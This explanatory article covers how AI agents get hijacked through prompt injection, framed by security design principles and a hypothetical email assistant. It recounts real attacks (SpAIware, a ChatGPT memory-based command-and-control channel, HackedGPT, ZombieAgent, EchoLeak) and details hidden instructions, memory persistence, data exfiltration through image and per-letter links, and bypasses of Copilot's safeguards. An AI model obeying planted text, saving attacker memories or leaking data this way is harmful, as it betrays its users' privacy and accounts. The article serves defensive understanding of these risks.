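# How poor design exposes AI systems to spyware, worms and misuse, and how they are protected

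## What makes an AI system insecure by design?

AI security deals with attacks on software built around AI models, and with attacks that use such software against other people. A chatbot that only answers questions can do limited harm by itself, because somebody has to act on the answer. Many AI systems now also read their users' mail, open web pages, keep notes between sessions, and send messages or run programs with their users' passwords. An attacker who takes control of such a system can use everything it has access to, and may be able to use it to spy on its owner or spread the attack to other systems. How easy this is depends heavily on what the system may read and do and whose instructions it follows, which designers decide before anyone writes code.

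### Models, agents and tools

These systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. The model keeps no record of a conversation. It can use only the patterns that training left in its parameters and the context window, which is the text it processes at once. This text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier actions. Software around the model assembles it for each step.

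A model on its own only produces text, so developers make an agent by connecting a model to software that lets it act. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that fetches a web page, writes a file or sends a message.

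The scaffolding puts a description of each tool into the context window. To call a tool, the model produces text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in its inputs. The scaffolding then runs the function, adds the result to the window, and has the model continue. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call. Typically, the scaffolding holds the passwords and executes the calls, so it can block a call regardless of what text the model has produced. But everything a tool returns, including a stranger's web page, goes into the same window as the developer's instructions.

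Persistent memory and skills are two common additions that put more text into the context window. Persistent memory is notes or files that the system saves and loads again in later sessions, so an assistant can "remember" a user's preferences even though the model itself retains nothing. A skill is an add-on package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in a particular company's expense forms. The instructions go into the context window, and the code runs with whatever access the agent's software allows.

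### The older vocabulary of malware

Malware is software that someone plants in a system to do harm. NIST's glossary includes viruses, worms, trojan horses and spyware in the term. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs and, by one definition in NIST's entry *virus*, cannot run until somebody runs the infected program. A worm needs no host program, and NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines it as a self-contained program that copies itself and spreads over networks.

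Spyware gathers information about people or organisations without their knowledge. One of NIST's definitions of *spyware* adds that the program periodically reports back to its home site. This ongoing traffic distinguishes spyware from a single theft of data. Getting the data out is called exfiltration.

A trojan horse is a program that looks useful but hides a harmful function. According to NIST's *trojan horse*, it sometimes gets past security by exploiting the legitimate permissions of whoever runs it. Machine-learning researchers also use "trojan" for a hidden change to a model that an attacker can trigger with a rare signal. NIST's *trojan* lists "backdoor pattern" as another name for this, and "backdoor" is the less confusing word.

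A bot here is a computer that an attacker has secretly compromised and controls remotely, and a botnet is a collection of these computers. The attacker controls them through a channel called command and control. According to MITRE's *Command and Control*, a page in a public catalogue of attack techniques, attackers commonly make this channel look like normal traffic.

Several of these names can apply to one piece of malware, because "worm" describes how it spreads, "trojan" how it gets in and "spyware" what it does once there. Most of the definitions describe malware as a program, but in an AI system planted text can sometimes do the same thing, and then it makes sense to use the same word for the text.

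### Hijacking, abuse, and malware with a model inside

News of "AI in a cyberattack" can refer to three situations that have little in common.

- **An outsider hijacks someone else's AI system.** The user is honest and so is the company that runs the service. The attacker may not even have an account. The main route is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and the victim is usually the system's own user.
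- **A customer abuses an AI service.** Here the attacker is the user, who signs up and asks for help with a break-in or a fraud. Nobody has hijacked anything: the system does what its user asks, and the victim is somebody else.
- **A model is part of the malware.** The attacker's program consults a model while it runs, either over the network or by carrying an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The victim need not use AI at all.

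Hijacking and deliberate misuse require different remedies. A company can train its model to refuse requests for malicious code and close the accounts of customers who keep asking, although it cannot cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. These measures do little against hijacking, because the instruction an outsider plants may be ordinary in itself, such as forwarding a document. Limiting what an assistant can access helps protect its user against hijacking, but does little to stop a customer who builds an agent to attack others.

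CAISI made part of this distinction in its January 2026 notice, which asked for advice on making agents secure and said it did not want comments on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. The notice did include a risk that involves no attacker, in which an uncompromised model pursues the wrong objective and causes damage. That problem is separate from the three above, although some of the same limits on access would reduce the harm.

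### Bugs and design faults

Security engineers distinguish between bugs and design flaws in software. *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) reports on a workshop where practitioners from companies and universities compared the flaws they had found in their own design reviews. It defines a bug as a problem in the implementation, such as when a programmer counts one place too far in a list or calls the wrong system function. A design flaw may also show up in the code, but it comes from a mistake in deciding what the code should do.

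Suppose a company specifies an assistant to summarise mail and gives it permission to delete every file on the computer. If the programmers implement that specification perfectly, the assistant will pass every test against it, and there will be no faulty line of code to patch, because the flaw is the permission itself. Arce and colleagues thought the industry had put much more effort into finding bugs than into finding design flaws like this, many of which had been well known for decades.

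Two of their ten rules apply directly to AI systems. One is never to assume trust, so a system should treat data from an untrusted source as compromised until proven otherwise. The other is to keep data strictly separate from control instructions. A database query built by pasting a visitor's input into a command breaks this rule, because part of the input may then run as a command. They advise designers to avoid interfaces that take data and instructions in a single string of text.

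A context window is that kind of interface. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in the text they receive. If so, a designer who wants to follow the rule has to enforce it in the software around the model.

### Three principles from 1975

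The standard for judging such designs is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), written when many people shared one machine and should not all have had the same powers over it. It lists eight design principles, three of which come up repeatedly with AI agents.

**Least privilege** means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but he may have no authority to print the whole passenger list, which he doesn't need for his job. The airline can then be sure that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management. The principle limits the damage a mistake can do, though it doesn't prevent mistakes, and it leaves fewer programs to audit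 when someone suspects misuse.

**Complete mediation** means checking every access to every object, every time. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Both are difficult with AI agents. An "always allow" button is one such shortcut. The scaffolding can detect that the model has produced a tool call, but the model produced it from everything in the context window, and nothing in the call reliably shows whose text led to it.

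**Fail-safe defaults** means that a system denies access unless someone has permitted it, so anything nobody has thought about stays blocked. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses it and a user soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, the system allows whatever the designer forgot to forbid, and perhaps nobody notices in normal use. Richard Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

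The other five principles also matter, though less often. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping protective parts small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Nobody can inspect a large model that way, which is a reason to put the checks outside it. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys instead of one. A person who must approve an agent's payments holds the second key. But constant approval requests may conflict with *psychological acceptability*, which means designing protections that people will routinely use correctly. Arce and colleagues observed that people who must constantly retype their passwords get used to typing them whenever a box appears, which makes them easy to deceive.

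These principles have been adopted unevenly. Smith found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work by 2012, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". CAISI reported that organisations had begun to apply least privilege to their agents by January 2026. Saltzer and Schroeder never offered the list as a guarantee. They pointed out that security is a negative requirement, so proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every threat.

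### The confused deputy

The design fault that best describes AI agents is called the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story that Hardy called nearly true, from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write to any file in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and they were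 lost.

Hardy then looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The compiler could have rejected file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could have rejected the system directory, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. Rejecting the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and the programmers would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when somebody else later gave the compiler its licence.

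Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources: the customer who started it and its own licence. It should have used its own authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use. Such a program is called a "confused deputy" because it acts for others with powers they lack and cannot distinguish those powers from theirs.

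Tymshare first tried a patch, a system call that let a program "switch hats" and choose one of its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. The ticket both identifies the file and proves the right to write to it, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write there.

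David C argues that designers should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, at least in principle, because its code wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model handles its user's request and a stranger's message in the same process of continuing text, so it has no separate places in its code where a programmer could do this. David C concludes that designers can lower the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to remove the fault, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

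He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is least privilege again, applied moment by moment. The drawback is that an assistant that follows the rule strictly loses most of its powers as soon as it opens a message from outside, and handling those messages is most of an email assistant's job.

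### An email assistant

In a hypothetical example, the office manager of a small company has an email assistant, an agent with four tools. Each morning she asks it which emails need an answer. It reads the inbox, opens a supplier's web page to check a delivery date, saves a note that she prefers short replies, and sends the replies she has told it to handle.

| Tool | What it reaches | Whose text it can put in the context window |
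|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Every message and attachment, including contracts, invoices and password resets | Anyone who knows the address |
| Open web pages | Any address on the public web | Whoever wrote the page, and anyone who can post a comment on it |
| Save memories | Notes that load at the start of every later session | The assistant itself, drawing on whatever was in the window when it saved the note |
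| Send mail | Anyone in the world, under the manager's name | Nobody directly, though replies arrive in the inbox |

A design trusts a text when it lets that text steer the system without a further check. This design trusts the developer's standing instructions, the manager's requests, the saved notes and any skills she has installed. Its designers meant emails and web pages only as material to summarise or consult, but all of these texts arrive in the same context window. Two of the tools also send information out. One sends email, and the other opens web pages, which gives each page's server the address the assistant requested.

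The assistant does badly against the principles of 1975. It needs only the first tool to summarise the inbox, but it has access to all four all day. It is allowed to write to any address that nobody has blocked. For each outgoing message, the mail server checks only that the request carries the manager's credentials, and every request from the assistant carries them, no matter whose text led to it.

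## How can a piece of text take control of an AI system?

An attacker who knows the office manager's email address can take over her email assistant without her password. The attacker sends her what looks like a supplier's question about an invoice, with an added line telling the assistant to find her latest password-reset message and forward it. The line is in white text on a white background, so she doesn't see it. Attackers already send such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both AI assistants and human readers.

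The next morning the manager asks which emails need an answer, and the attack unfolds in four steps.

1. The scaffolding puts the developer's instructions, the saved notes and her request into the context window. The model produces a call to the inbox tool.
2. The scaffolding runs the call and adds the new messages to the window, including the attacker's.
3. The model continues the text. The window now holds two requests, hers and the attacker's. If the model acts on the second, it produces a call that searches for the reset message.
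4. With that message in the window, the model produces a call that sends it to the attacker, and the mail server accepts the call as hers.

The assistant may then write the summary she asked for, and she has no reason to suspect anything.

### Why labels don't settle who is in charge

The outcome depends on the third step, which developers try to influence. Chat software wraps each piece of text in markers that give its role, such as developer, user or tool result, and training teaches the model to give these roles different weight. But the markers are part of the text the model reads, and nothing forces the model to follow them. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), role labels are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

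In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far models rely on the markers. They trained small classifiers to read a role from a model's internal activity. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. Then they labelled text written by real users as tool output. In four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, because the way it sounded outweighed its label.

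How strongly a command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same file-stealing command in web pages, framed it in 212 ways, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent obeyed in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70% of those where it registered most. Stating that the text came from the user was among the more effective framings.

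Another of their attacks imitated the working notes that some models write before answering. Ordinary injections against an agent succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on most of the models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, but adding forged notes raised this to between 56 and 70%. These models are old by late 2026, and the measurements of models' internals cover only the four open-weight ones. Still, the results suggest that a model can resist familiar attacks without reliably tracking where its text came from.

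### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In the first public examples, the attacker was the person using the software. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to do so. The next day, the software developer Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The security company Preamble had privately reported the problem to OpenAI that May. Within days of Goodside's demonstration, people were hijacking a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work.

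This is direct injection, where the attacker types into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the system will read for somebody else, as in the manager's case. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They described how an attacker could leave the text on a web page, email it to an assistant, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. They also noted that a system that both reads and sends email could spread an attack. Indirect injection is the more serious problem for agents, because one page containing planted text can reach everyone whose assistant opens it.

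People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its training taught it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. An attack may need both, but the attacker in the example has no refusal to overcome, because forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an email assistant. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, worried that developers who confuse the two will ignore injection because they see it as a way to embarrass the company that made the model.

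### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which exploits programs that paste a visitor's input into a command written in SQL, a database language. Programs can prevent this by using a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, even if it looks like a command.

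In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar for models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two slots, but instructions placed in the data slot still worked. A few days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-slot solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models of the time.

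David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully cured in the way SQL injection was, because models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He also warned that history could repeat itself, since SQL injection became rare in websites only after a decade of break-ins.

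### Does the argument hold?

This argument has a gap. "Predicting the next token" describes what a model produces, and in principle a model could learn to predict, every time, that a good assistant ignores commands in an email. To show that the problem can't be fixed, one would have to show that no amount of training could teach a model to do this.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove this. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same list whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. They asked how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the numbers inside the model. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

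error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns and 1 if their patterns never overlap. Any overlap therefore means some errors. They added that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same message in endless ways. They concluded that a model which processes both kinds of text together cannot guarantee perfect prevention.

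The proof establishes less than it first appears to, because Pant and colleagues partly assume the overlap instead of deriving it. Overlap is obvious for single words, but later stages of the model's processing could in principle carry a record of where each word came from, and for those stages the overlap is an assumption. The measurements by Ye and colleagues are some evidence that it holds in real models. The security property Pant and colleagues use also requires that re-encoding a message never changes what the model authorises, so even a model that consistently obeyed every injected instruction would satisfy it.

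An error rate above zero can still be small. With a TV of 0.98, it would be 1%. But even that rate would offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a separation is only probabilistic, attackers can run a search program to find the inputs that get through.

Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce the separation, such as a model with two separate encoders or a system where an ordinary program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. Their argument applies to current models used on their own, and a developer can still put a firm boundary around one.

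A different criticism is that even perfect separation would not be enough. A database can store what is in the blank without interpreting it, but an email assistant has to interpret messages and often act on them. When a real supplier asks for another copy of an invoice, the manager probably wants the assistant to deal with it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden disclosure looks legitimate, and that stricter rules will end up blocking legitimate disclosures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that hostile data can corrupt the inputs to a tool call even if the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an assistant that pays bills could send money to the wrong account if an invoice contained false bank details.

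Attacks have become much harder to carry out. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without getting it to reveal a secret. In a test Anthropic commissioned in July, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent, Claude Code, running three newer models. But the following month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same agent that worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to run code hidden in a downloaded archive. The agent didn't have to obey a planted instruction, so a defence aimed only at instructions would have missed the attack.

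David C's conclusion holds if it is about what can be guaranteed, because nobody has shown how to make current models immune to hijacking. But this does not mean that every email from a stranger will hijack a well-trained model.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for data theft, one kind of harm an injection can do if it gets through. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The manager's assistant meets all three conditions, and her inbox alone is enough to meet the first two.

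If the assistant has no access to private data, perhaps because it uses a separate mailbox for public enquiries, an attacker can still hijack it and send fraudulent replies in the company's name, but can't steal anything confidential. If it reads only documents the manager wrote, an outsider can't get text into its context window unless the manager pastes it in. If it can't send data out, the attacker's text can still distort the summary the manager reads, but the assistant can't send her password reset to the attacker.

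Vendors usually block the ways an AI system can send data out, since that leaves the product most useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which became widely available in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests, though OpenAI acknowledged that injected text could still affect the answers. Some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook, because even loading an image can do it. Claude's web tool, for example, would not open addresses the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a website could exploit this by offering one link per letter, so that Claude spelled out its user's name through the links it followed. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw.

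The trifecta doesn't cover sabotage. An agent that can delete files needs only the untrusted content to become dangerous.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack so that security teams can find places to interrupt it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-stage version for promptware, its term for prompts engineered to behave like malware.

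| Stage | With an email assistant | With ordinary malware |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | A malicious file or exploit reaches the computer |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse | The program gains an administrator's rights |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out which tools and data it can reach | The attacker studies the target, usually before getting in |
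| Persistence | The text survives in a saved note or a stored email | The program installs itself so that it survives a restart |
| Command and control | A saved note makes the assistant fetch new orders from the web | The program contacts the attacker's server |
| Lateral movement | The assistant passes the text on or sets off other applications | The program spreads to other computers |
| Actions on objective | Theft, fraud or running the attacker's code | The same |

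The seven stages have the same names as in ordinary malware attacks, but two of them differ. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking the model, so that it does something it is already able to do but would otherwise refuse. Reconnaissance happens after the break-in instead of before it, because the planted text can instruct the model to gather information about its surroundings.

An attack may skip stages. The theft of the manager's password reset, for example, uses only the first and last stages. But command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet.

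Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 covered more than three stages. Seven of the twelve from 2024 covered at least four, as did fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026. None of the 36 covered more than five. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers built most of these attacks as demonstrations, so the trend reflects what products allowed and what researchers thought to try, and is poor evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

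### Is it really malware?

Calling a sentence in an email "malware" arguably overstates its power. Unlike a program, which does what its code specifies, injected text works only if the model follows it, and it can never do more than the application permits. In several of the 36 cases, the text only installed conventional malware, which carried out the rest of the attack. An essay version of *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) is open to this objection because it compares such attacks to Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya, which crippled companies around the world in 2017. It also claims that the model processes a planted instruction with the same authority as a system command, which is hard to reconcile with the 0 to 2% success rates that Ye and colleagues found for ordinary injections on most of their models.

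Malware has always depended on something else to run it. A malicious script on a web page does nothing without a browser, and the browser limits what it can do. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that having a model process untrusted text can amount to running a stranger's code. This is almost literally true of an agent that can use a computer's command line, because the text can lead the agent to download and run any program. Unreliability also matters less when an attack is easy to repeat. A text that works one time in fifty would still hijack about 200 assistants if 10,000 of them read it.

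Both views are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the agent's permissions. Brodt and colleagues describe the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". David C's confused deputy better explains why injection works, but the chain is more useful for deciding where to stop it. For instance, the manager's assistant could be blocked from saving notes in any session where it has read outside mail. An injection might still succeed in that session, but it could not plant a note that loads the next day.

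## How does an AI assistant become spyware?

The attacker who emailed the office manager got one password-reset message, and the theft ended with that session, whereas spyware keeps collecting data across sessions. To turn her assistant into spyware, an attacker needs two faults in its design. The assistant must be able to send data to a stranger, and untrusted text must be able to write to its memory, so that the attacker's instruction loads again the next day.

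In 2024, ChatGPT's macOS app had both a memory that attackers could write to and a channel for sending data out, which together are more useful to a spy than either alone. An attacker who has only the channel must get text into the context window again for every theft. Write access to the memory alone lets an attacker make the assistant repeat falsehoods for months, but reveals nothing about the user.

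### SpAIware

The older flaw was the one that let data out. A model can put an image in its answer by giving the image's web address, and the chat app then requests the image from that address. If the address belongs to an attacker and the model has written some of the user's data into it, the data ends up in the attacker's server log. Johann Rehberger, who later found the attack on Claude Code, reported this to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check for whether an address is safe to display. But each app had to apply the check itself, and at first only the web version did. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Android and macOS apps were released with the same flaw.

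Then OpenAI gave ChatGPT persistent memory, with a tool that the model could call to save notes about the user. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a May 2024 post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes his tests of whether a stranger's text could trigger the tool. A Google document and an uploaded image could both plant false memories. He could add dozens at once or delete all the genuine ones. Web pages were harder to use, because ChatGPT at first refused to call the memory tool after browsing. Rehberger found two ways around this, neither fully reliable, and concluded that the refusal came from the model and not from a control in the software.

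OpenAI closed Rehberger's report about false memories as a "model safety issue", meaning the model had behaved badly, rather than as a security vulnerability. Rehberger considered it a security vulnerability because a stranger's document could alter the user's stored profile and, through it, every later conversation.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two faults. He named it SpAIware, and Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how it worked:

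1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contains planted text.
2. ChatGPT follows the text and saves a memory. The memory is an instruction to add an image from the attacker's server to every answer, with the conversation written into the image's address.
3. The user later opens a new chat, and the software loads the planted memory along with the genuine ones.
4. ChatGPT answers as usual and adds the image, which can be invisible. The app requests it, and the attacker receives both the user's message and the reply.

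The user has to open the poisoned page only once, because the last two steps repeat in every new chat as long as the memory stays in place.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by closing the image channel, but the fix did not stop websites and documents from writing memories. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly and watch for the "Memory updated" notice, which was the main sign that a memory had changed.

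### Remote control

An attacker can plant a memory that makes an AI assistant fetch new instructions from the web, so the memory doesn't have to contain the whole plan. Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT at the Black Hat Europe conference, creating a command-and-control channel. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* explains how he built it.

Rehberger put the orders on GitHub, a site where developers share code, because url_safe classed it as safe. ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had opened, so a second visit to the same page would have returned the old orders. To avoid this, he had ChatGPT keep a counter in its memory and open the next numbered page each time. He had planned a daily check-in, but in the demonstration ChatGPT checked for orders whenever a new conversation began. The orders made ChatGPT change the name it had stored for the user and generate an image.

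To get data out, Rehberger needed a trusted domain whose visitor log he could read. Microsoft's cloud storage service was trusted, and its customers can inspect the requests made to their own storage. An attacker could use this method to direct many compromised accounts from one place, which Rehberger saw as the basis for a new kind of botnet. He reported the findings to OpenAI in early October 2024, weeks after the SpAIware fix. His recommendations included asking users before saving a memory and stopping automatic tool calls once a conversation contained untrusted text.

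### ChatGPT after SpAIware

By 2025 OpenAI had put more barriers between outside text and users' data. Researchers at the security company Tenable concluded from their tests that ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that SearchGPT could not see the user's memories. In theory, an attacker who hijacked SearchGPT would therefore have no user data to steal.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven flaws and techniques that together defeated this design. SearchGPT's summary of a page became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT treated it as its own writing. Tenable planted text that made SearchGPT end its summary with instructions, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent the next message. A display bug hid the instructions from the user. Tenable used the same method to plant a memory that made ChatGPT leak data with every later response.

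Tenable got its text into ChatGPT in several ways. It put the text in a comment under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. It also set up websites on obscure subjects that showed the planted text only to OpenAI's browser. Once a site was in the search index, a user could fall victim by asking a question about its subject.

Tenable got data out by exploiting the link check, which always approved Bing's domain. Bing's search results use links on that domain that redirect to the listed sites. Nobody can add data to these links, so Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and made ChatGPT spell out the data through the links to those pages. Ayush Paul used the same method against Claude in 2026.

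OpenAI fixed some of the flaws. Tenable did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o, but several of the attacks still worked on ChatGPT 5. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack only on 4o. It did not expect a systematic fix for prompt injection in the near future.

ChatGPT could by then also connect to a user's Gmail and other accounts, and OpenAI had added rules for this. ChatGPT could open web addresses only as supplied, with no data added. It could not use its memory in a chat where it had used a connected account, and it could not open an attacker's address that came from memory. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes how it got past all three rules.

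Radware's planted email contained a web address for every letter and digit, so ChatGPT could spell out data without changing any of them. The restriction on memory prevented ChatGPT from opening a mailbox and then using its memory, but it could still read its memory and then open the mailbox. Radware therefore put its first instructions in a file. When the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved two instructions to its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker, and carry out the instructions in it, whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses used to leak the data came from the email, so the rule about addresses in memory did not apply.

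OpenAI had forbidden certain combinations of steps, but Radware found one it had missed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is meant to avoid this weakness. Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm without stealing anything, by altering a medical history in ChatGPT's memory so that ChatGPT gave misleading advice.

The victim's employer might not notice such a theft, because the requests leave from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer. The same was true of ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. ShadowLeak worked every time in repeated controlled tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* dates the fix to 16 December. The fix stopped this attack,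 but documents, tickets and emails in connected accounts can still carry a stranger's text into ChatGPT's context window.

### EchoLeak: a mailbox as the memory

A workplace assistant can leak data repeatedly even if nobody tampers with its memory feature. It searches the company's stored emails and records, which outsiders can add to. A planted email stays in the mailbox after the first theft, so the assistant may find it again.

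Microsoft 365 Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had this weakness. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, discovered the attack in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved seemingly relevant passages from the mailbox and company files. Aim's long email repeated the instructions under many office topics so that Copilot would retrieve part of it for a wide range of questions.

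The instructions had Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the address of an image. Microsoft had four safeguards in the way, and Aim got past each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email was phrased as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing the same link.
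- The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it was given, so Microsoft's own server passed the data on.
- Copilot normally names its sources. The email asked the reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The Teams service was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its approved status on behalf of a stranger. Ravia sees the deeper fault in Copilot, where an email from outside the company could direct the model to the company's internal data. He calls this an "LLM scope violation". As far as Aim knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

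Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the EchoLeak attack the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from an AI system in production. Willison (2025) described it instead as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, which again relied on the lethal trifecta. Willison is right about the mechanism, but EchoLeak was an advance because the victim only had to ask the assistant an ordinary question. In earlier demonstrations, the user generally had to point the assistant at a malicious page.

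According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft later began removing the alternative links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it. They recommend keeping outside mail separate from internal documents in the context window, but accept that such restrictions may make Copilot miss relevant information.

A year later, researchers at Varonis found another way to take data from Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that their attack, SearchLeak, chained three bugs and could steal emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a link to Microsoft's real website. Varonis explains in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that the first bug let text in the link's address enter Copilot as a prompt. Microsoft has fixed this too, under a separate CVE number issued in June 2026.

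### SalesBleed: a web form as the way in

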